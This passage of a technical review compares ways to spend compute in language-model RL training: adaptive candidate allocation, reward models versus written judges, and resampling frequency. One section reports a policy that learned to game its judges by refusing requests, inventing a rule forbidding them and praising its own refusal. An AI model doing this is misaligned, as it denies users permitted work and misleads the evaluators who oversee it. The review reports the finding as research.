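3. A standard exact algorithm, dynamic programming, finds the set of Ns with the highest total value within the budget.
4. Prompts that the policy always solved get a small minimum, such as two candidates. Prompts that it never solved share whatever the others don't need.
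5. The software sends each candidate to a free GPU worker as a separate job, so that a prompt with 90 candidates doesn't hold up one worker.

The first factor in the value is the chance that a prompt's candidates include both right and wrong answers. The second approximates how much one update would raise p, the prompt's success rate, if they do. This second factor peaks at p = 1/3 and is nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.

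Take a batch of only three prompts, with 24 candidates to divide and a minimum of two each. Maximizing the total value gives this result:

| Success rate (p) | p(1 − p)² | Chance of a useful group at N = 8 | Adaptive N | Chance with adaptive N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 99% | 7 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 57% | 15 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 57% | 2 | 18% |

Six candidates move from the easy prompt to the hard one because there is little left to gain from success on the easy prompt, and one more moves from the middle prompt to the hard one. Total value rises by about 8%. The share of candidates in useful groups rises from 71% to 80%, but the expected number of useful prompts falls from 2.1 to 2.0. Li and colleagues report that their method raised the share of useful candidates by 20% to 40%, but that share can rise because the useful groups are larger, even if no more prompts produce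 a signal.

The accuracy results are better evidence. The team trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 1,000 updates and compared the results with GRPO's at the same total number of candidates. Average scores rose by 1.9, 2.3 and 3.8 points on three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gain is 2.7 points based on the reported averages, but only about 0.6 based on the individual benchmark scores listed beside them.

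Adaptive allocation helped most on a small budget. With an average of four candidates per prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 45.5 with adaptive allocation and 39.8 with equal allocation. Equal allocation scored about 45.5 with eight candidates per prompt, which supports the claim that adaptive allocation can save half the compute. It helped only modestly on the hardest problems. Although some prompts had received as many as 93 candidates, 3,596 problems remained entirely unsolved after training, compared with 3,793 under equal allocation.

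The calculation takes only one or two seconds per batch, so the accuracy of its inputs is a bigger concern. One epoch lasts about 70 updates, so each estimate of p comes from a policy that has since changed. Estimates for easy prompts are also very coarse, because with two candidates the observed rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A prompt with p = 0.9 has an 81% chance of appearing fully solved. It also has an 18% chance of an observed rate of 0.5, which would give it a large and mostly wasted allocation in the next epoch. A pipeline that uses each prompt only once has no earlier results from which to estimate p.

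The budget is also measured in candidates rather than tokens. Hard problems often lead to longer answers, and when they do, moving candidates to them uses more compute even though the total N is unchanged.

### Allocating by the noise in the gradient

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, start from RFT. With equal allocation, easy prompts supply most of the correct answers, while the few correct answers to hard prompts give a noisy estimate of what the policy should learn from them. If prompt i gets n_i candidates, its contribution to the variance of the update is at most

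G_i² / (p_i n_i)

where p_i is its success rate and G_i measures how strongly its correct answers push on the policy's parameters. Minimizing the sum over all prompts with a fixed total makes n_i proportional to G_i/√p_i. A prompt with a 10% success rate therefore gets twice as many candidates as one with 40%, if their correct answers push equally hard.

This rule would give many candidates to prompts with almost no chance of success, so Yao and colleagues add a term that reduces the allocation when the success rate p is very small. With their settings and equal values of G, the allocation peaks at a success rate of about 3% and shrinks at lower rates.

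The method gets both quantities from probe samples. About every ten updates, it draws several answers to each upcoming prompt, counts the correct ones and measures their gradients. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this cut the number of updates needed to about half with 8 probes and an average of 8 training candidates per prompt, and to about a quarter with 32 of each.

Those speedups count updates but not probes. If the probe answers aren't also used for training, 8 probes plus 8 training candidates double the sampling per prompt. Halving the number of updates then saves training compute but no sampling compute, and sampling is usually the slower part. In the setting with 32, total sampling would fall by about half.

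Final accuracy improved mainly for the smaller model. Its five-benchmark average rose from 36.4% to 39.6% with a variant of RFT and from 38.1% to 40.4% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.1 points with the RFT variant and 0.8 points with GRPO.

### Sampling until the group is useful

Probes can fail on hard prompts, where they matter most. At p = 0.1, all eight probes are wrong 43% of the time, and a method that relies on them may then drop a prompt that the policy can solve. Xiong and colleagues avoid estimating p in advance. Their best-performing method samples in rounds and stops sampling a prompt once it has enough right and enough wrong answers, or after 32 candidates. It then keeps four candidates for the update, if possible two right and two wrong, but calculates the average reward from every candidate sampled.

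The table compares this method with GRPO at N = 4.

| Policy | GRPO accuracy | Adaptive accuracy | Time per update, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3% | 47.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3% | 54.6% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.9% | 29.1% | not given |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 67.6% | not given |

On the smallest Qwen model, the adaptive method matched GRPO with 16 candidates, which scored 47.3%. It generated roughly 8 to 10 candidates per prompt and trained on only four. By the earlier formulas, it used about 42WL FLOPs per prompt, compared with 128WL for GRPO.

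The adaptive method is slower per update, taking 290 seconds instead of 102, partly because each round ends only when its slowest answer is finished. Xiong and colleagues don't report the time for GRPO with 8 or 16 candidates, so it is unclear whether the adaptive method is faster than raising N. They expect generation to be much faster without the wait between rounds.

Another version of their method estimates p from past results, distributes about as many candidates across prompts as GRPO uses at N = 8, and trains on all of them, so the two use nearly equal compute. On the same model, it scored 46.5%, against 46.1% for GRPO. This 0.4-point gain is far smaller than those in *Knapsack RL*, which suggests that much of the headline improvement over GRPO with four candidates comes from sampling more.

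### Do easy prompts deserve more sampling?

Knapsack RL gives the minimum number of candidates to prompts that the policy nearly always solves, while the method that waits for both right and wrong answers keeps sampling them in search of mistakes. After about 300 updates, the second method needed more sampling again because mistakes had become hard to find. Xiong and colleagues also tried stopping as soon as there were enough correct answers, which avoids this extra sampling. That version scored 1.5 points lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on the other three. For most of these policies, searching for rare mistakes had a small benefit at best.

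Adaptive allocation can also change the training objective. If all candidates count equally in the update, a prompt with 15 candidates has more influence than one with two. Xiong and colleagues intend this effect. Sampling in proportion to 1/p, where p is a prompt's success rate, maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. Part of the gain might therefore come from giving hard prompts more weight rather than from recovering lost signals. However, reweighting alone can't replace the extra samples, because a group with no correct answer contributes nothing at any weight.

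Newer methods address the weak estimates. According to the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, VIGOR draws a few probe samples for each prompt and reached its target accuracy in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer candidates. KGPS models how success rates drift as the policy learns, and it increases the uncertainty assigned to estimates as they age. It used 83% fewer candidates than dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new groups and discarding the useless ones until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling has to draw many more candidates once most prompts are easy, so the reduction would be smaller against ordinary GRPO. The survey found no comparison of these estimators on a common workload, and 12 of the 17 methods in this family had no measurement of the time saved.

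The evidence for these three methods comes from math problems graded by a checker, and the case for adaptive allocation is weaker with a reward model. Reward-model scores rarely tie, so there are few groups without contrast to eliminate. Prompts still differ in how widely their scores are spread. A team could draw four candidates for every prompt, drop the prompts whose scores are nearly identical, and use the saved compute on new prompts, but this would help only if the spread reflected real differences in quality rather than noise in the scorer.

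## How much should be spent on scoring?

A more accurate scorer selects better training data from the same candidates, but the compute it uses could generate more candidates instead. The amount of compute depends mainly on whether the scorer has to generate text.

### What each kind of scorer costs

By the earlier formulas, a program that compares final answers costs almost nothing, and a reward model with V parameters takes 2VL FLOPs to read an answer of L tokens. A judge also writes. If it writes J tokens of reasoning per verdict and gives K verdicts on the same answer, the cost per candidate is

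2V(L + KJ)

This assumes that the software processes the answer once and reuses the result for every verdict.

Suppose the policy, reward model and judge each have 8 billion parameters, the policy writes a 500-token answer, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per verdict. The table compares the compute and time needed to score the answer with those needed to generate it. The times use the earlier H100 estimate that a FLOP takes 5.6 times as long in generation.

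| Scorer | FLOPs, relative to generating the answer | GPU time, relative to generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Program | about 0 | about 0 |
| Reward model | 1 | 0.18 |
| Judge, one verdict | 3 | 2.2 |
| Judge, three verdicts | 7 | 6.2 |

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 solutions per competition problem from a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model added 2% to the FLOPs, while having a 32-billion-parameter judge write one verdict per solution added over 150%. On one H100, sampling took 1,434 seconds, the reward model took 1.7 seconds, and two written verdicts per solution took 3,424 seconds. The judge was also about 21 times as large as the reward model, so only part of the difference comes from writing verdicts.

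Some judges generate far more tokens than the model they check. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one attempt at a solution. Including the tokens it read, the verifier used as many tokens on one problem as 19 attempts.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve a judge's verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof. Its agreement score on pass-or-fail decisions stayed at 0.840, while the price of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. But more reasoning effort raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 0.72 to 0.84. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps most when a judge has to check steps, as in mathematics and code. It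 adds little on factual recall, and it sometimes makes a verdict worse by introducing irrelevant considerations.

### Better scores or more candidates?

If the scores and true quality of a prompt's candidates are jointly normal with correlation r, the true gain from best-of-N is r times the gain in score. With r = 0.6, going from 8 candidates to 16 raises the true gain from 0.85 to 1.06 standard deviations. Keeping 8 candidates and raising r to 0.7 gives a slightly smaller gain of 1.00. The table shows how accurate the scorer would have to become to match a doubling of N.

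| Candidates (N) | True gain at r = 0.6 | True gain with twice as many | r needed to match without more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.62 | impossible |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.68 |

Raising the scorer's correlation with true quality from 0.6 to 0.7 helps less than doubling the number of candidates if there are fewer than about 17 to start with, and more if there are more than that. With only two candidates, even a perfect scorer can't make up for having so few to choose from.

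The two options also differ in how much compute they use. With 8 candidates and a reward model the size of the policy, the FLOPs needed to double N could instead run a reward model three times as large, or the judge in the example above with one verdict per candidate. Either would have to raise r from 0.6 to 0.74 to be the better use of those FLOPs. The GPU time needed to double N could run a reward model 7.6 times the size of the policy, because models process existing text much faster than they generate new text. The judge compares less well on GPU time. It takes as long as going from 8 candidates to about 21, so it needs an r of roughly 0.8.

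Averaging several verdicts also raises r. If each verdict has correlation r with true quality and the errors are independent, the average of K verdicts has a correlation of

√( K r² / (1 + (K − 1) r²) )

If a single verdict has r = 0.6, averaging two raises r to 0.73 and averaging four raises it to 0.83. Judging 8 candidates twice would then give a gain of 1.04, almost as much as judging 16 once, with half the sampling. But a model tends to repeat the same mistakes when it judges a candidate again, so the figures for repeated judging are upper limits.

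The normal model fails when a scorer's largest errors occur mostly among its highest scores, which is the overoptimization problem discussed earlier. It also doesn't describe right-or-wrong tasks, where no scorer can help if every candidate is wrong.

Even where the model fits, r is easy to overestimate. It must be measured among answers to the same prompt, because a reward model can do well across a whole dataset just by recognizing which prompts are easy. The value of r also changes during training. If the spread in candidate quality halves while the scorer's errors stay the same size, r falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

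### Solving against verifying

The clearest measurement of this trade-off comes from test-time sampling. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a fixed compute budget per problem. The first generates as many solutions as possible and returns the most common answer. The second generates fewer solutions, has a verifier write K verdicts on each, and returns the solution with the highest average verdict. The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with a fine-tuned copy as the verifier.

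Measured in units of one solution, S solutions with K verdicts each cost

S(1 + λK)

where λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. The fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

Singhi and colleagues found that, including the compute for verdicts, verification needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. Verification looks more efficient if only solutions are counted, because with 32 verdicts per solution it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. Voting also needed less compute with other models and tasks, though the ratio varied widely.

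| Model and task | Compute to match voting | Improvement over voting's best | Compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder mathematics (AIME 2024) | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, competition mathematics | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, competition mathematics | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, science questions | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
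| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Verification beats voting on large budgets because voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions in the main experiment. Some of the gains are tiny in absolute terms, such as 2.5% on the science test, which is fewer than two of its 64 questions. Verifier quality mattered a great deal. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt.

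Singhi and colleagues also fitted how the best mix of solutions and verdicts changes with the compute budget C. For the main model, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and verdicts per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best mix therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. The number of solutions also grew faster than the number of verdicts per solution for the other two models they fitted.

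This comparison carries over only partly to preference pipelines. Like the earlier voting results, it applies most directly to a team that needs labels for problems without reference answers. Open-ended prompts have no most common answer, so the realistic alternative to a judge is a reward model.

Even then, a reward model may be a better addition to voting than a judge. With 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues got 66.6% from voting and 60.8% from the reward model's top choice. Adding up the reward model's scores for solutions with the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total gave 68.8%. Such combinations beat the written judge until compute reached about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs per problem, slightly more than sampling 32 solutions requires.

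### Larger reward models in training

In experiments by Hou and colleagues, replacing the 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points with PPO and 1.6 with GRPO at four candidates per prompt. At 16 candidates, the gains fell to 0.6 and 0.8 points.

These gains are small, but they required less arithmetic than the gains from more candidates. The earlier formulas for GRPO imply that switching to the larger reward model at N = 4 raises total arithmetic by about 43%. Quadrupling N with the smaller reward model raises it by 300%, but added only 1.1 points with GRPO.

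The benefit was consistent in mathematics, science and coding, but the smaller reward model did clearly better on open-ended answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preference data. A given reward model also helped less as the policy grew. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement from reinforcement learning fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

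Hou and colleagues attribute the gap between training and best-of-N selection, mentioned earlier, to inaccurate rewards or weaknesses in the training method. Part of the gap is probably inherent in training. In best-of-N, a better ranking immediately gives a better answer to the test question, but training helps only if what the policy learns from other questions carries over. Random scoring errors also matter less in training because they partly cancel over thousands of updates, while in best-of-N each error can cause a good answer to be rejected. A larger reward model that mostly removes random errors would therefore help selection more than training.

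Resistance to systematic errors may be a better reason to use a larger reward model. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, were more robust to answers unlike their training data. It still used checkers for mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2%.

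In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in online DPO for creative writing. For each update, they sampled two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. A fixed 32-billion-parameter judge then rated the policies on an Elo scale, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

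With a policy and a judge of 4 billion parameters each, the average over the five best checkpoints was 1,467. Using a 14-billion-parameter judge raised it to 1,630, while using an 8-billion-parameter policy with the original judge raised it to 1,645. If judges give only a short verdict and training uses every pair, compute per prompt is 20WL + 8VL, so both changes gave similar gains for about 70% more compute. The larger policy writes better responses even before training but takes more compute to run afterward, which favors the larger judge if the model will have many users.

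### Does a reasoning judge train a better policy?

Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. Even among reasoning judges, accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. An earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

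*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The study trained policies with GRPO and used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. With verdict-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters, every policy ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor ratings from the reference. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters produced policies that the reference rated highly, and longer reasoning helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference rose from 79.9 to 89.3 on a 100-point scale as its average reasoning length grew from 43 to 982 tokens. Serving the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

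The policies' answers undercut this success. The additional judge compute had produced an 8-billion-parameter policy that was better at deceiving judges. It had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. This fooled both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing.

In both studies, the winning judges worked the same way as the reference. Liu and colleagues' reference, GPT-OSS-120B, reasons before it scores, while Raychev and colleagues' gives only a verdict. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also lost their advantage when they hadn't learned from the reference's reasoning. Each result may therefore partly reflect similarity to the reference rather than better judgment. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only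 side in 42, which is close to chance. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. Neither study is good evidence for spending more on written reasoning when the goal is quality people would recognize.

### Screening and finalists

A pipeline can save compute by using a large judge model only where it is most likely to help. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between answers, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and the judge 88.1%. Sending the most unfamiliar 44% of pairs to the judge gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 77.1% when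 a similar number were chosen at random.

Unfamiliar pairs took the judge longer, so those 44% of calls needed 53% of the time that judging every pair would have taken. Routing 18% of pairs raised the trained policies' length-controlled win rate only from 25.4% to 26.5%, and random routing reached 26.0%, so the differences are within the likely noise.

This kind of screening can't catch the reward model's confident mistakes. Training will tend to push the policy toward outputs that exploit those mistakes, since they earn high scores and never reach the judge.

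A pipeline can also score every candidate with a reward model and send only the finalists to the judge. Suppose the reward model has r = 0.6 and there are 16 candidates. Its top choice gives a true gain of 1.06 standard deviations. A perfect judge that sees only the reward model's top four would reach about 1.6, compared with 1.77 if it saw all 16. The pipeline would thus get about 90% of the possible gain with a quarter of the verdicts. However, the finalists may be the answers most likely to have scored well because of the reward model's flaws, so the judge should not share those flaws.

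Narrowing the candidates to a few finalists saves even more compute when the judge compares answers in pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. Cutting eight candidates to three finalists reduces the number of pairs from 28 to three. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with one that scored each answer separately.

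### Dropping candidates before they finish

Stopping weak candidates early saves compute on sampling as well as scoring. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts with as many candidates as a GPU can hold while the answers are short. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers and the method stops the lowest-scoring share, such as half. The rest continue until memory runs short again. With one pair of models, a single GPU reached reward scores that would have taken ordinary best-of-N 16 to 32 GPUs. The comparison ran best-of-N on a basic generation program, which probably inflates the advantage. The method also helped less with an instruction-tuned model, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to stop.

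Training pipelines usually draw far fewer candidates, so the saving is smaller. Suppose N is 8, the reward model is the size of the policy, and the software stops half the candidates a quarter of the way through. Sampling and scoring then take 22WL FLOPs instead of 32WL, a saving of 31%, including the extra pass over the unfinished answers. Checks need less compute with a small scorer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) used probes with 19 million parameters to guide generation, and estimated lower total compute than high-budget alternatives. Frequent checks may be unnecessary. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking a quarter as often reached similar peak accuracy on AIME with fewer FLOPs.

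Reward models normally learn from complete answers, so they score partial ones less reliably. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out that speculative rejection discards a candidate permanently, which rules out an answer that starts badly and then recovers. Over several rounds of training, this could teach the policy to favor starting well over reaching a sound conclusion.

A pipeline can also avoid starting candidates it may not need. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scores two solutions, and the model generates more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 using 75% as many tokens as majority voting. The rule suits RFT, which needs only correct solutions, but if the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the search ends and that solution goes into the training data.

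Sun and colleagues tested early rejection only at test time. In training, methods that learn from bad answers need some of the candidates it removes. For DPO, a team could let a few randomly chosen candidates finish regardless of their partial scores and take the rejected answer from those. For GRPO, the average reward of only the remaining candidates would be too high, so training would make some answers less likely even though they are better than the policy's usual ones.

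## How often should candidates be resampled from the updated model?

Once a team has fixed the number of candidates, it can generate all of them from the starting policy before training begins, split them over a few rounds, or generate a small batch before every gradient update. Each option takes almost the same amount of computation, so the choice is between candidates from a more recent policy and less time spent waiting.

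Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each refresh leaves most GPUs idle for five minutes while the longest answers finish and the new parameters reach the generating software. Refreshing before every update wastes 83 hours. Refreshing every 10 updates wastes about 8 hours, and refreshing every 100 wastes 50 minutes. The step from 1 to 10 removes 90% of the waiting, so longer intervals have little left to save. (Letting generation continue during updates also reduces the wait, at the price of slightly stale data.)

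Even transferring parameters can take hours in total when updates are frequent. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites queries for a video search service. Each transfer takes only seconds for a policy with 7 billion parameters, but the service makes tens of thousands of updates a week. At three seconds each, 20,000 transfers would take almost 17 hours. The developers instead build a set of preference pairs once per phase and train on it for an epoch before sampling again.

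### What a fresh draw adds

If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the team draws 64 candidates at the start, there is a 47% chance that at least one is correct. If none is, extra epochs on those candidates won't expose the policy to a correct solution. The team could instead draw 32 at the start and the other 32 after training on other problems. If that training raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of finding a correct solution rises to 86% with the same number of candidates.

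Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, derive a general version of this argument for checkable rewards. They compare the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β with the best policy that can only give answers from the stored set. The restricted policy falls short by

β ln(1/m)

where m is the probability that the unrestricted policy gives to the stored answers. Extra epochs don't change m, but new candidates do. Long answers rarely repeat, so m is usually tiny, and the formula would predict enormous losses if a network could only reproduce what it had stored. Networks generalize, so the result is better at showing what extra epochs can't fix than at predicting the size of the loss. In single runs with Qwen models, training on one draw leveled off and refreshing the sampler brought further gains.

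*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that resampling from the updated model can make DPO improve the policy faster. The first batch of pairs moves the policy toward the target, so the next batch contains more of the comparisons that matter near the target. To reach an error of ε, the number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/ε² if they all come from the starting policy, but to ln(1/ε) with iterative DPO. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many pairs without resampling and twice as many with it.

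The proof assumes a simple class of policies and labels that follow people's true preferences. It also requires each batch to exceed a minimum size, which grows as the starting policy's coverage of good answers gets worse. Splitting a fixed budget into too many rounds could make the batches smaller than that minimum. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that chooses the most informative pairs in advance and needs only two rounds. Neither guarantee applies when the reward model is flawed, and each new round is then another opportunity for overoptimization.

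### From one draw to a draw per update

In the most direct test, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates from two judge models, all in percent. The math and AlpacaEval results come from separately trained policies.

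| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not given | not given |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not given | not given | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

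Two column headings in the published chat table appear to be swapped. The scores labeled AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge have the kind of error range that the paper uses for Arena-Hard, and another table in the paper matches the GPT-4o figures above. The rise from 21.3% to 60.1% mentioned earlier for online DPO is therefore probably an Arena-Hard result, and the corresponding AlpacaEval rise is from 32.0% to 62.8%.

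On mathematics, the three refresh intervals are indistinguishable, since the Math500 results have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. All three are well ahead of offline training, so refreshing far less often than full synchrony still keeps most of the benefit of fresh data. With 64 prompts per update, s = 100 lets the software generate candidates for 6,400 prompts at a time, enough to keep its batches full. Lanchantin and colleagues tested nothing between s = 100 and no refreshing at all, so the experiment doesn't show where the benefit starts to disappear. They also don't report how much time the longer intervals saved.

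Online training beat offline training by 30 points on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, and by 5 points on Math500. The gap is larger in chat partly because training raised scores much more there overall. Offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain on Math500. On AlpacaEval, it achieved 46% with GPT-4-1106 as the judge but only 24% with GPT-4o.

Chat training also seems to require more frequent resampling. Lanchantin and colleagues dropped s = 100 for chat because training was too unstable with their settings. They had only 1,000 chat prompts and used 32 per update, so the policy would have gone through the set about three times between refreshes. Their β was also a tenth of the value for mathematics, which allows the policy to drift faster. The distance the policy moves between refreshes is probably a better guide to a safe interval than the number of updates. Even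 s = 10 may have been slightly too long. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it scored 43.0, compared with 49.8 at s = 5 and 50.4 at s = 1, although it did better than s = 5 on AlpacaEval.

In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online training updated DPO's reference model as well as the sampling model, while offline training kept the original reference. Some of the five-point gap could come from updating the reference. In the chat runs the reference never changed, so the resampled candidates are the more likely cause of the difference there.

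### Is GRPO less tolerant?

DPO can train on preference pairs from any source, but GRPO is designed for candidates from the current policy or a very recent one. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only at s = 1.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, tested a longer interval. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, sampling 64 times as much data every 64 updates instead of sampling before every update. Ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse on this schedule, even though the total amount of data was the same.

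Two changes to the loss function eliminated the drop in accuracy from sampling less often. The first replaced the model in the denominator of GRPO's probability ratios with a recent copy of the policy every 12 to 24 updates. The second limited each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. With both changes, accuracy on Math500 after 1,600 updates was 59.3%, the same as for ordinary GRPO with sampling before every update.

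On chat prompts, the changes even made stored answers from other models about as useful as fresh ones, for both DPO and GRPO. The modified offline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took over 12 times as long. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, so a stale reference may cause some of the harm attributed to stale candidates in other experiments.

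The stored answers still have to be reasonably likely under the starting model. When Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of the data with the lowest average token probability, results were significantly worse than with the rest.

### Fresh answers or wrong answers?

Unlike single-round RFT, GRPO samples from the current policy and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared the two methods on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter base model. A typical problem asks the model to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and report the median. A program checks the answer.

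RFT and GRPO each drew 19,200 candidates per set of 100 prompts. RFT drew 192 per prompt from the starting policy, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several epochs. GRPO drew 64 before each of 300 updates. A third set contained the 73 prompts that the starting policy solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. On this set, Chaudhry also ran RFT in three rounds.

| Prompts | RFT, one draw | RFT, three rounds | GRPO |
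|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | not run | 74.3% |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | not run | 78.8% |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The policy scored 67.3% before training, so one-draw RFT barely changed its accuracy. GRPO was ahead by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain RFT's weakness, since Chaudhry tried 27 configurations for RFT and only one for GRPO.

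The two RFT columns for the curated prompts give the most direct evidence on how often to resample. Both runs used 14,016 candidates, but one drew 192 per prompt at once and the other drew 64 per prompt in each of three rounds. The three-round run scored 3.2 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.2. But it also made 18% more updates, and re-evaluating a model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. On a separate set of harder problems, the gain was only 0.3 points.

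GRPO's advantage can't be divided into 30% from refreshing and 70% from learning from failures. GRPO also refreshed its candidates 300 times instead of three, used a learning rate five times as high and had 37% more candidates on the curated prompts. RFT trained mostly on easy problems, because those supplied most of the correct answers. In the mixed set, hard problems contributed only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that RFT kept, but most of GRPO's gain there came from them. Keeping a fixed number of solutions per prompt might have narrowed the gap without any refreshing.

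*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) isolates the value of wrong answers more cleanly. The experiment sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which started at 55.6% accuracy. Training the model to imitate the correct solutions raised accuracy to 65.2%. Pairing correct and incorrect solutions from the same draw, and training with DPO plus an imitation term, raised it to 73.1%. Wrong answers therefore added about eight points without resampling from the updated model. This gain required the imitation term, since DPO without it reached only 61.8%.

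A few wrong answers per prompt may be enough for training. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct candidate for a prompt with every incorrect one, and this did not work noticeably better than using a single random pair.

Evidence also suggests that fresh data can reduce the need to train on wrong answers. Chaudhry cites a study in which imitating only correct answers came close to GRPO. That method resampled from the current policy at every iteration, with about 860,000 prompts available. Learning from failures may therefore matter most when prompts or refreshes are scarce, as they were in the counting experiment, but nobody has tested this directly.

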